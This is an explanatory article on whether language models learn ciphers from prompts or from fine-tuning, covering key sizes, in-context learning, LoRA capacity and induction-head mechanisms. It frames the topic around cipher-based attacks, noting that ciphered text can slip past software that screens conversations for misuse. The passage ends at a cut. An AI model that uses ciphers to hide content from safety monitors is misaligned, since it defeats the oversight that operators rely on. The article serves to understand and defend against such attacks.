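# Learning a cipher from the prompt or from weight updates, and what the difference means for prompt-based attacks

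## Ciphers, prompts and weight updates

A cipher is a reversible rule for rewriting text, and its key specifies which rule to use from a family of similar ones. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can learn an unfamiliar cipher in two ways. A user can put the key or some worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives, or a developer can train the model further on ciphered text, which changes the model itself. The difference matters for AI safety because software that screens conversations for misuse can miss ciphered text, and because a company can restrict training far more easily than it can restrict what people type.

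Suppose a cipher replaces a with t, b with q, c with e and d with m. Then "bad" becomes "qtm" and "cab" becomes "etq". Cryptographers call the original text plaintext and the encrypted text ciphertext. The list of replacements is the key, and a complete key of this kind would cover the other 22 letters too. No two letters share a substitute, so a t in the ciphertext can only have come from an a, and anyone with the key can recover the plaintext. Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, write this requirement as Dec_k(Enc_k(m)) = m, which means that encrypting a message m with the key k and decrypting the result with the same key returns m.

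### Kinds of cipher

The cipher above substitutes letters using an arbitrary table, so knowing that a becomes t tells you only that b cannot also become t. A shift cipher is the special case in which every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. The textbook *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) defines it for any shift k as numbering the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adding k to each number, keeping the remainder after dividing by 26, and turning the numbers back into letters. With k = 3, "CRAZY" becomes "FUDCB", with Z wrapping round to C. Shifting by −k undoes the change. A shift of 3 is called the Caesar cipher, after Julius Caesar, and a shift of 13 is called rot13. Applying rot13 twice restores the plaintext because 13 is half of 26.

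A Vigenère cipher cycles through several shifts set by a keyword. The keyword "cab" stands for shifts of 2, 0 and 1, so "add" becomes "cde". The two d's become different letters, which never happens with a single substitution table.

Codebooks replace whole words. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text in which every "school" becomes "apple". This works like replacing letters, but the key needs an entry for every word it covers, so it can be very long.

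### What a prompt changes and what training changes

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during pretraining. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet.

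Most classical ciphers work on letters, but language models work on tokens, which are often whole common words and otherwise pieces of words. "Bad" is probably a single token for most models, while "qtm", which hardly anyone writes, probably breaks into two or three. To swap letters, a model first has to work out how each token is spelled. This is easier than it looks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and it got 99.9% of them right.

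The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the million-token windows of its recent models hold roughly 2,500 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. A table of 26 letter pairs takes up a line or two, and a codebook of several thousand words would also fit.

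In-context learning means that a model does a task better because of what the prompt contains, with its weights unchanged. Suppose a prompt lists "bad → qtm" and "cab → etq" and ends with "dad →". If the model continues with "mtm", it has used the two examples. Researchers call such examples demonstrations, and a prompt with n of them is an n-shot prompt. The effect lasts only while the examples remain in the context window, so it doesn't carry over to a new conversation without them.

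Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. In the version OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes, the developer supplies examples of correct responses to prompts. For each example, the training program measures how improbable the model made the correct response, calculates which way to move each weight to make it more probable, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times. If the examples are in a cipher and the training works, the model can then turn "dad" into "mtm" without a table or demonstrations in the prompt.

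Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 131,072, or about 0.2% as many. LoRA is still a weight update, so what the model learns remains from one prompt to the next.

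### Four meanings of "learning a cipher"

Saying that a model "learned" a cipher can refer to at least four abilities: recall, application, inference and fluency. Evidence that a model has one of them is weak evidence that it has the others.

Recall means using a cipher that the model learned in pretraining. Rot13 is the standard example. Forum users hide puzzle solutions and spoilers with it, as Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, and tutorials on deciphering often use shifts of 1 and 3. Web text therefore contains many samples of all three ciphers. A model asked for "bad" in rot13 can answer "onq" without a key or an example. Recall can't help it decode "qtm", because people don't use the four-letter cipher above online.

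Application means using a key that the prompt states. Here the prompt contains the whole table, the question is how to write "dab", and the answer is "mtq". The model has nothing to discover, but the task was still hard in 2023. McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from an online news service, enciphered them with each of the 25 possible shifts, and had GPT-4 decode them. Every prompt named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but only 2% for a shift of 2. Accuracy reached 50% only for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and stayed below 3% for all the others.

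Counting back two places is no harder than counting back three, so the high scores are very unlikely to have come from following the stated rule. Recall is the better explanation. A tester who had tried only rot13 would have credited GPT-4 with an ability it lacked. The errors also suggest that GPT-4 was not following the rule. Given the ciphertext of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." under a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet.", which is good English with a roughly similar structure but almost none of the right words.

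Later models closed most of this gap. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) had models decode seven-letter words across all 25 shifts, reasoning step by step. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B got 0.8% right, GPT-4o got 79.5%, and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 98.4%. However a model settles on the shift, it still has to move all seven letters correctly, and a model that could handle only the well-known shifts could not score 98.4%. All three models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are limited evidence of how well the best models do today.

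Seven letters is a short message, though, and a rule that works on a short message can fail on a long one. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports a similar test with numbers instead of letters. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether every number in a sequence was positive, and told it to assume yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. The instruction helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew. The model is old and the task is not a cipher. But enciphering also requires the model to repeat one trivial step without a mistake, so a model that correctly turns "bad" into "qtm" might still garble a long message.

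Inference means working out the key from paired examples. If the prompt contains "bad → qtm" and "cab → etq" but no table, the first pair gives b→q, a→t and d→m, and the second adds c→e. That is enough to encode "dad" as "mtm". Fang, Mishra and colleagues make a related distinction between task retrieval, in which the examples trigger something the model learned in pretraining, and task learning, in which the model learns a mapping that was not in pretraining. Inferring an arbitrary table is task learning, while recognizing that ciphertext is in rot13 is mostly retrieval.

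A wrong answer on such a test is hard to interpret. If the model writes "dad" as "mtq", it may have misread the pairs, or it may have inferred the right table and slipped on the last letter. *Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests the two abilities separately. The researchers gave GPT-4 eight pairs of inputs and outputs and asked it to write a program for the rule. They then ran the program on new inputs in an ordinary Python interpreter, so GPT-4 never had to apply the rule itself. The programs scored perfectly on every task in the study, including the ciphers. When the researchers instead stated the rule and asked GPT-4 to follow it, perfect scores were rare. So GPT-4 could infer a rule correctly and still make mistakes applying it. However, two of the three ciphers were the Caesar cipher and Morse code, which are both famous, so GPT-4 may have recognised them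 from the examples instead of working them out. It would have to work out an arbitrary table such as a→t, b→q from the examples.

Fluency means reading and writing the cipher with no visible working. A model fluent in the four-letter cipher (extended to all 26 letters) could answer a ciphertext question in ciphertext without spelling out "b becomes q, a becomes t". This requires far more accuracy than a one-word test does. If a model gets each letter right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will write a 100-letter message without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

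A model can answer correctly without being fluent in a cipher, and the amount of working it needs is one way to detect this. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On ordinary sentences, o1 was about as accurate with a shift of 12 as with rot13, so the gap found in the earlier tests had nearly gone. But it used far more tokens on the shift of 12, and its accuracy on that rarer cipher also fell behind when the plaintext was an improbable string of words. So o1 had learned both ciphers by the standard of application, but it was less fluent in the rare one.

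Being able to recall a cipher does not guarantee being able to write in it fluently either. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) could not get four open models to write legible rot13 from a prompt, even when it listed letter pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it from the prompt alone. They got a related model to do it by fine-tuning a small set of added weights.

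### Who controls each route

If only weight updates could teach a model a new cipher, a company that runs its models on its own servers could block this route to misuse by controlling access to fine-tuning. It could vet customers, inspect their training data, or withdraw the service. OpenAI is withdrawing its service. According to its fine-tuning guide, the platform is closed to new users, and its retirement schedule lists January 6, 2027 as the end date for self-serve training jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Such controls don't cover models with downloadable weights, which anyone with the hardware can train.

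If a prompt can teach a model a cipher as fine-tuning does, guarding fine-tuning will not prevent cipher-based attacks, and any defence has to work on the conversation itself. Whether a prompt is enough may well differ between the four abilities. Someone who wants to pass a single short message through a cipher might need only a model that can apply a stated key slowly, writing out each step. A long exchange in ciphertext requires something closer to fluency, and it is much less clear that a prompt can provide that.

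## How much a cipher's key contains and how many examples reveal it

A model can use an unfamiliar cipher correctly only if its prompt or its training data contains enough information to identify the key. A key picked at random from N possibilities contains log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

### The size of a key

A shift cipher has 26 keys, counting the shift of 0, so its key contains log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A Vigenère key contains that much for each letter of its keyword. In a substitution table, "a" can become any of 26 letters, "b" any of the remaining 25, and so on, so there are 26! (26 × 25 × ... × 1) possible tables. A codebook that shuffles 50,000 words among themselves has 50,000! possible keys.

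| Cipher | Possible keys | Size of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 26 | 4.7 bits |
| Vigenère, six-letter keyword | 26⁶, about 309 million | 28 bits |
| Letter substitution | 26!, about 4 × 10²⁶ | 88 bits |
| Codebook of 50,000 words | 50,000! | about 708,000 bits (89 kilobytes) |

A letter key contains 88 bits, or 11 bytes, the space a computer normally uses to store eleven letters of plain text. The codebook's key is about 8,000 times as large.

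These sizes are correct only if every key is equally likely. People often pick keywords they can remember, and a keyword from a dictionary of 50,000 words contains less than 16 bits, however long the word is.

### What paired examples reveal

One pair of plaintext and ciphertext letters reveals the key of a shift cipher. If a becomes d, the shift is 3. A Vigenère cipher with a known keyword length requires one pair for each position in the keyword. For a substitution cipher, each new pair gives one entry in the table. The four pairs a→t, b→q, c→e and d→m reveal 18.5 of the table's 88 bits, but they don't show how to encrypt "zoo", except that z and o can't become t, q, e or m. After 25 different pairs, the last entry follows by elimination.

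Ordinary text supplies some letters far more often than others. About 12.7% of the letters in English text are e, and about 0.07% are z. If a letter has frequency p and each letter of the text is an independent draw, the chance that it hasn't appeared after n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. That letter also makes up a share p of any new text, and a reader can decode it only if it appeared in the examples. Adding up over the alphabet gives the share of new text that the examples make readable:

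readable share = Σ p(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| Letters of paired text | Different letters seen, on average | Readable share of new text | Chance that e hasn't appeared | Chance that z hasn't appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 of 26 | 75% | 3% | 98% |
| 100 | 21 of 26 | 97% | about 1 in 800,000 | 93% |
| 400 | 23 or 24 of 26 | 99.6% | practically zero | 74% |

A line or two of examples makes most new text readable, but revealing the complete key takes far more. Even after 1,000 letters, z is missing about half the time. The readable share also overstates how well whole messages can be read, because one missing letter can spoil a message. The chance that a new 100-letter message uses only letters already seen is about 14% after 100 letters of examples and 72% after 400. All these figures are approximate because they treat letters as independent draws, while in real text a letter can cluster,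 as z does in an article about Zanzibar.

Korrapati and colleagues used a reader of this kind as a baseline for their own model: a program that looked up the pairs it had seen and left a space for every other letter. A language model can do better because it can use its knowledge of English to guess the missing letter in "_uick".

The choice of examples matters more than their number. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" uses the whole alphabet in 35 letters, so that sentence and its ciphertext reveal the entire key. Stating the key directly takes 26 entries. Extra demonstrations of ordinary text mostly repeat common letters, so if they improve a model's accuracy, the reason may be practice rather than new information about the key.

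Examples reveal a codebook much more slowly. The 100 most common English words make up about half of all written text, so a fairly short set of examples makes roughly half of a new message readable. Revealing the rest takes far more text. A word that occurs once in a million words has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million words of paired text. The only practical way to supply a whole codebook is to write out the table.

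### Ciphertext without plaintext

A reader with only ciphertext can sometimes find the key, because few of the possible strings of letters make sense as English. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how much ciphertext this takes.

A letter from a 26-letter alphabet can carry up to 4.7 bits, but in English text it carries only about 1.5 because the letters around it make it partly predictable. The other 3.2 bits are redundancy, so a random string of n letters reads as English with a probability of about 2^(−3.2n). If someone tries all 2^88.4 substitution tables on a ciphertext of n letters, about 2^(88.4 − 3.2n) wrong tables will happen to produce English. That number drops to one when n = 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters, a length Shannon called the unicity distance. A longer ciphertext usually has only one sensible reading, while a much shorter one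 has several, with no way to know which is right.

The figure of 28 is rough. Many tables produce the same reading because they differ only in letters that a short message doesn't contain. Shannon corrected for this and got about 27 letters, and he reported from trials that the true figure was between 20 and 30. His estimate of redundancy was lower, about 2.3 bits per letter, and simply dividing the key's information by it would give 38. His introduction gives about 30 because it mistakenly puts the base-10 logarithm of 26! at about 20 instead of about 27, as noted by the editors of an earlier version of the paper hosted by IACR, an association of cryptology researchers.

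A shift cipher's key can be found from much less text. Shannon worked through an example whose plaintext was "creas", as in "increase". Given the first four letters of ciphertext, the most likely reading was "pern", at 63%, while the correct reading, "crea", was at 37%. The fifth letter showed that "creas" was correct. One ciphertext letter paired with its plaintext letter would have been enough to find the key.

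The calculation assumes a reader with unlimited time who can test every key. Testing all 26! tables at a billion per second would take about 13 billion years. Practical solvers avoid this search by using letter frequencies and common words, but those clues are unreliable in short texts. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to solve substitution ciphers with the spaces and punctuation left in. On texts under 30 characters, it often made five or more errors. At about 75 characters, more than 90% of its solutions had at most one error, and from about 150 characters, it was error-free about 95% of the time.

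ALICE could solve new ciphers after training on about 1,500 tables. It can't have memorized the answers, since there are 4 × 10²⁶ possible tables. Its weights contain a method for finding keys, and the information about each key comes from the ciphertext.

### One accounting for prompts and fine-tuning

That division makes the two routes hard to compare, because a failure could mean either that the model lacks information or that it can't use what it has. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) derives an equation that separates these causes and applies to both prompts and fine-tuning.

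The measure of success is code length. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of x, the answer's code length is −log₂ x bits. That is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2, and about 4.7 bits for 1/26. The gain from a set of examples is the number of bits by which they shorten the correct answer's code length.

Let a be the correct answer to a new question and Z be whatever the model keeps from the examples. For a prompt, Z is the cache of intermediate results that the model computes as it reads. For fine-tuning, Z is the changed weights. Write M₀(a) for the probability the model gives the answer without the examples and M(a | Z) for the probability it gives with them. Write P for the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would give. Then

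M(a | Z) / M₀(a) = [P(a | Z) / P(a)] × [P(a) / M₀(a)] × [M(a | Z) / P(a | Z)]

because P(a) and P(a | Z) cancel on the right. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging over keys, examples and questions then gives

expected gain = information stored + correction of the prior − loss in use

The information stored is the mutual information between the answer and Z, the amount by which Z reduces a perfect reasoner's uncertainty about the answer. The correction of the prior is the number of bits the model lost before it was given any examples, perhaps because it assigned too much probability to English words when the answer was a single letter. The loss in use is the number of bits by which the model falls short of a perfect reasoner with the same Z. Chlon and Huang call this decoding loss, but it is not specific to ciphers. Neither the correction nor the loss can be negative.

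Suppose the question is which plaintext letter q stands for, and all 26 are equally likely. Without examples, the model gives half its probability to answers that aren't single letters and spreads the other half evenly over the alphabet. The correct letter gets 1/52, which costs 5.7 bits. The prompt then supplies the whole table, and the model gives the correct letter a probability of 1/2, which costs 1 bit. The gain is 4.7 bits, and it breaks down like this:

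- The information stored is 4.7 bits, because the table takes a perfect reasoner from 26 candidates to one.
- The correction of the prior is 1 bit, because ruling out everything but single letters doubles the correct letter's probability from 1/52 to 1/26.
- The loss in use is 1 bit, because the table justified certainty and the model only reached 1/2.

Examples enciphered with the wrong key can still help a model by correcting its prior. They contain no information about the right key, but they show that the answer is a single letter, which is worth up to 1 bit here. Improvement after a few demonstrations is therefore good evidence that the model inferred the key only if the model improves more than it would with wrong-key examples.

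### What fine-tuning can add

Now give the same examples to the same model by both routes. Both start from the same M₀, so the correction of the prior cancels:

fine-tuning gain − prompt gain = (information stored in the weights − information stored in the context) + (loss in use from the prompt − loss in use after fine-tuning)

If the examples fit in the context and the cache preserves them, the context stores everything they contain about the answer. The weights can't store more than that, so the first bracket is at most zero. Since the loss after fine-tuning also can't be negative, fine-tuning can beat the prompt by at most the prompt's loss in use, which is 1 bit in the example above.

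For a complete letter table, the limit holds even if fine-tuning uses far more ciphered text than the prompt does. The table already determines how to encode and decode every letter, so extra text can't provide more information about the key and can only make the model better at using the key. The limit doesn't apply to writing a good answer in the cipher, which takes other knowledge that training might supply.

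The limit can be large, though. A model that knows the answer is a letter but ignores the table loses all 4.7 bits, and training could in principle recover them all. So the result doesn't show that prompts work as well as fine-tuning. But it does imply that a model lacks the skill to apply the key if it fails when the prompt contains the whole key. GPT-4's failures on a shift of 2 are an example, since those prompts named the shift.

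A long ciphertext without plaintext is a more extreme case. 150 letters of ciphertext almost always determine the key for the letters that appear, but a model that can't solve the puzzle can use almost none of that information. ALICE does well because training enabled it to use more of it.

The inequality also works in reverse. If fine-tuning does better than a prompt containing the same data, the prompt's loss in use is at least as large as the difference. Chlon and Huang measured this difference for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on four passages of Shakespeare that fit in its context window. Fine-tuning was better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so GPT-2 lost at least that much when given the passages as a prompt. GPT-2 is too old for this figure to indicate the size of the loss in current models.

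Text "fits in the context" only if the model can still reach it when it answers. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) describes tests of a model that could look back only 4,096 tokens. The researchers hid a password in prompts of various lengths. The model retrieved 29 of the 30 passwords within 4,096 tokens of the prompt's end and none of the 30 farther back, even though those prompts were accepted in full.

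### Room in the weights

Fine-tuning has to store the key in the weights, and several groups have measured how much weights can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The researchers kept adding strings until the total amount memorized stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

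At that rate, a letter key needs the capacity of about 25 weights, and the 50,000-word codebook needs about 197,000. Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives about 2 bits per weight for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 in a different test with random labels. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, the codebook would take up only about 0.01% of the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights.

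LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so its capacity could be a tighter limit. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight on a small model, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. They also trained a rank-1 adapter, with one column in B and one row in A for each matrix, on a model with half a billion weights. The adapter had 550,000 trained weights and stored about 1.2 million bits, more than the codebook needs. These results come from long training runs devoted to memorization, and an ordinary fine-tuning job may store much less. Even if a model stores the table, it may not be able to apply it.

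Chlon and Huang prove that weights can fully reproduce what a model does with a prompt only if they store at least as much information from the prompt as the model's answers reveal. If a model uses a codebook from its prompt perfectly, and the questions cover every entry, a fine-tuned replacement needs room for all 708,000 bits, compared with 88 bits for a letter cipher.

### Room in the prompt

A letter table has 26 pairings, which fit easily in any modern context window, but some models can't keep track of that many. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models a list that assigned a task to each of several names, added some distracting text, and asked for one of the tasks. They recorded the list length at which accuracy fell halfway to chance. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion weights, that length ranged from 3 pairings to 24,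 the most that this version of the test could register.

The exact scores are imprecise. OPT-1.3B, for example, scored 10 on this test and 38 on a finer version. All the models are also small by current standards, and many date from before 2023. Still, the result clearly shows loss in use, because the whole list was in the prompt and the models mixed up its entries.

Larger models do far better. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) filled prompts with facts about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, many of them nearly identical, and asked for individual values. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered every question correctly with up to 7,000 facts, which took up 97.5% of its 200,000-token window. A prompt with 8,000 facts was too long to submit. GPT-4o answered none of the questions correctly with 3,000 facts.

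A codebook entry is shorter than one of those facts, which took about 27 tokens each. If an entry takes four to six tokens, 50,000 entries take 200,000 to 300,000. That would fill or overflow a 200,000-token window but use less than a third of a million-token one. It is less clear whether a model could use such a table reliably, because decoding a 100-word message takes 100 correct lookups, while Zahn and Chana asked for one fact at a time. Decoding a short message requires only the entries for its own words, but a model that has to reply in the code may need any entry in the table.

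Long conversations can also lose information, because some systems summarize earlier text to make room. When Zahn and Chana had Claude condense 2,000 facts into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long, it could then answer only 40% of questions about them. Information left out of the summary is gone from the context, so the limit on what fine-tuning can add no longer applies.

The same is true of a codebook too big for the context window, and here fine-tuning can give the model more information than the prompt can. Chlon and Huang demonstrated this effect on number problems, using a small transformer that could read only the last 16 examples. Its performance from the prompt stopped improving beyond 16 examples. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data and was ahead from 256 examples onwards.

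## How a transformer applies a cipher shown in its prompt

When a prompt contains a whole cipher table, the model still has to find the right entry for each letter it decodes. Transformers do this through attention, which lets each position in the text take in information from earlier positions.

### Looking up a letter

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. At first the vector represents only the token and its place in the text. The model then updates the vectors layer by layer, and each layer contains several attention heads. A head turns the current position's vector into a query, which describes what to look for. It compares the query with a description of each earlier position and gives each one a score. (Researchers call these descriptions keys, but they have nothing to do with cipher keys.) The head then copies in information from the positions,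 weighted by their scores:

weight of position j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of i)

The weights add up to 1, so a position that scores far above the rest gets nearly all the weight.

Take the cipher in which "bad" is "qtm" and "cab" is "etq". Suppose that every letter is one token, and that the prompt gives each ciphertext letter followed by its plaintext letter:

q b t a m d e c t a q b

The model now has to decode "mtq". Getting from the new m to the answer d takes two steps:

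1. In an early layer, a head at every position copies in the token just before it. The vector for d now also records that d came right after m.
2. In a later layer, a head at the new m searches for a position that came right after an m. It finds d and copies it, which makes d the most probable next token.

The next ciphertext letter is "t". In the prompt, "t" is followed by "a" both times, so the head splits its weight between the two positions containing "a", and "a" gets their combined weight. The "q" leads to "b" in the same way, and the result is "dab".

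Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found this mechanism in the weights of a two-layer transformer trained on lists of items and labels, each list followed by an item to label. They explain that one layer is not enough because the vectors for d and the new m start with nothing in common, so no comparison can connect them until an earlier layer has copied m into d's vector. They also proved that, in a simplified version of the model, the training time needed for the mechanism to appear grows with the square of the context length.

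Long tables make the search harder. Suppose the matching position scores 5 and every other position scores 0. With 26 pairs in the prompt, the match gets about 74% of the attention weight. With a codebook of 50,000 pairs, it gets about 0.15%, because the small weights on the other roughly 100,000 positions add up. To get 90%, the match needs a score of about 6.1 with 26 pairs and 13.7 with 50,000.

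The four-letter example is also easier than a real cipher because no letter appears in both the plaintext and the ciphertext. In a full table, every letter appears in both. If the prompt also showed that k stands for m, it would contain "k m" followed by some unrelated ciphertext letter. A head that copies whatever follows an m could then copy that unrelated letter. To avoid this, the model has to distinguish ciphertext m's from plaintext m's.

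### A letter the prompt never showed

Suppose the next ciphertext letter is x, which hasn't appeared in the prompt. No earlier position comes right after an x, so the search finds no match.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers on arithmetic problems whose symbols changed meaning from one prompt to the next, as ciphertext letters do when the key changes. A single attention head did most of the copying of answers from the prompt. When the researchers transplanted its output from a prompt with a copyable answer into one without, the probability of that answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. When the fact the head needed was missing from the prompt, it often attended to its own position and promoted no symbol strongly. When the researchers added a false version of a fact alongside the true one, the head promoted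 both answers. A wrong pair in a cipher prompt would probably have a similar effect.

The model could still solve many problems that can't be solved by copying, partly by ruling out answers. On problems designed to test elimination, it was right 97% of the time with 50 facts in the prompt and 92% with 100. Elimination also works for ciphers, but it helps less. With four letters taken, x still has 22 candidates, so a random guess is right about 5% of the time, while always guessing e, the most common English letter, is right about 15% of the time.

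### Induction heads in language models

Researchers call a head that performs the second step of this lookup an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behavior on repeated random tokens. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes B more probable. This works for any A and B, so it can work on strings that never appeared in pretraining, including ciphertext.

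Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In the models they trained, induction heads formed at the same point in training that the models suddenly got better at using context. Removing the heads from small models took away much of that improvement. Their evidence for large models was only correlational.

Later work found that induction heads matter less for many ordinary tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights and gave them language tasks with ten demonstrations. Accuracy depended mostly on a different group, function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy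 about as much as disabling heads at random. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with Olsson and colleagues' findings mainly to different measures. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than accuracy on a task.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) calls a task extractive if the answer is in the prompt and abstractive if the model has to supply it. Completing "Greece: Athens, Egypt:" with "Cairo" is abstractive. Decoding a cipher letter is extractive if the prompt has already paired that letter with its plaintext. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights but left out of its training signal every token it could have predicted by copying. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than a normally trained model's, and it did worse on most extractive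 tasks. On 34 abstractive tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model.

Ciphertext also resembles nonsense, which makes exact copying more important. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that language models have some heads that copy individual tokens and others that copy the meaning of whole words. With the token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B could still translate words and give synonyms, but it could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased when asked to copy a sentence. A paraphrase may be good enough for ordinary text, but applying a cipher requires the exact letters.

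Tests on meaningless patterns support this view. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) gave Llama-3-8B ten examples and had it tell four-letter strings such as "XHXH" from random ones. Disabling the 1% of heads that behaved most like induction heads cut its accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads cut it only to 85.9%. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on made-up token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance.

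None of these experiments used a cipher, but together they make it likely that a language model relies heavily on induction heads when it decodes from pairs. It probably uses many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights, and only 4 in models with a built-in copying component. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), it took 107 heads in one 3-billion-weight model and 111 in another to reproduce how they label a sentence from examples. Individual heads can also be less precise than the two-step account suggests. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), four heads that looked up a codeword each put only 14% to 27% of their attention on its first mention, though that was at least 42 times as much as on a typical other position.

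### A small model trained to decode

Korrapati and colleagues tested in-context decoding on actual ciphers. They trained a transformer from scratch with 9.5 million weights and a vocabulary of the 26 letters, using English web text in lowercase with no spaces or punctuation. Each training prompt used a new random substitution table and alternated ciphertext and plaintext letters, as in the example above. The model learned to predict each plaintext letter from the current ciphertext letter and the pairs before it. It was trained on more than 250,000 prompts, far too few to cover the possible tables, so it couldn't have memorized the answers.

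Korrapati and colleagues compared the transformer with two simple programs. The lookup decoder, described earlier, used only the pairs in the prompt. The letter-frequency decoder also filled each gap with the most common English letter not yet taken. On new keys, the transformer's accuracy was slightly higher than that of both programs and rose at about the same rate as the number of pairs increased. The researchers conclude that the model did more than copy, since it got some letters right whose pairs weren't in the prompt. That seems correct, but the small gap between the model and the lookup decoder suggests that lookup accounts for most of the model's accuracy.

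When the messages were random letters instead of English, the transformer stayed close to the two programs but needed more pairs to reach a given accuracy. This is partly because random text doesn't favor a few common letters. After 25 pairs, a perfect lookup decoder can decipher about 75% of new English letters but only 62% of random ones.

A Vigenère cipher requires a different lookup because the shift depends on a letter's position. The model has to find a pair enciphered with the same keyword letter, work out its shift and apply it to the current letter. Korrapati and colleagues trained a model on keywords of exactly 32 letters. With 32 pairs in the prompt, which reveal every shift, it decoded perfectly. With fewer pairs, its advantage over the simple programs came largely from knowledge of English, since it did much better than they did on English text but only about as well as the letter-frequency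 decoder on random letters.

The same model did badly when the keyword length changed. With 16-letter keywords, it eventually reached high accuracy, but only after 32 pairs, twice as many as necessary. With 20-letter keywords, it stayed near chance however many pairs it was given. It had probably learned to look back exactly 32 pairs, which finds the right shift for a 16-letter keyword but not for a 20-letter one, because 32 is a multiple of 16 but not of 20.

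Training on a mixture of keyword lengths from 4 to 32 helped only partly. Accuracy leveled off at around 70%, even with 1,535 pairs. A simple program that tested each possible keyword length got everything right after 32 pairs.

These experiments show that a model's weights can hold a method for using keys while the prompt supplies the key. The method can be narrow, as the Vigenère failures show. The model could use any 32-letter keyword given in the prompt, but the prompt couldn't enable it to use a 20-letter one. The method used by ALICE, Shen and Smith's cipher solver, is also stored in its weights. ALICE decrypts a text in a single pass through the network, without searching through possible keys.

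Korrapati and colleagues' results are weak evidence about commercial language models. Their model was tiny and learned only this task, and they present most results as graphs without exact figures. A general-purpose model has to learn the method from ordinary pretraining or from later training on other tasks, but it is also far larger and may learn more flexible methods.

### Why one summary of the pairs is not enough

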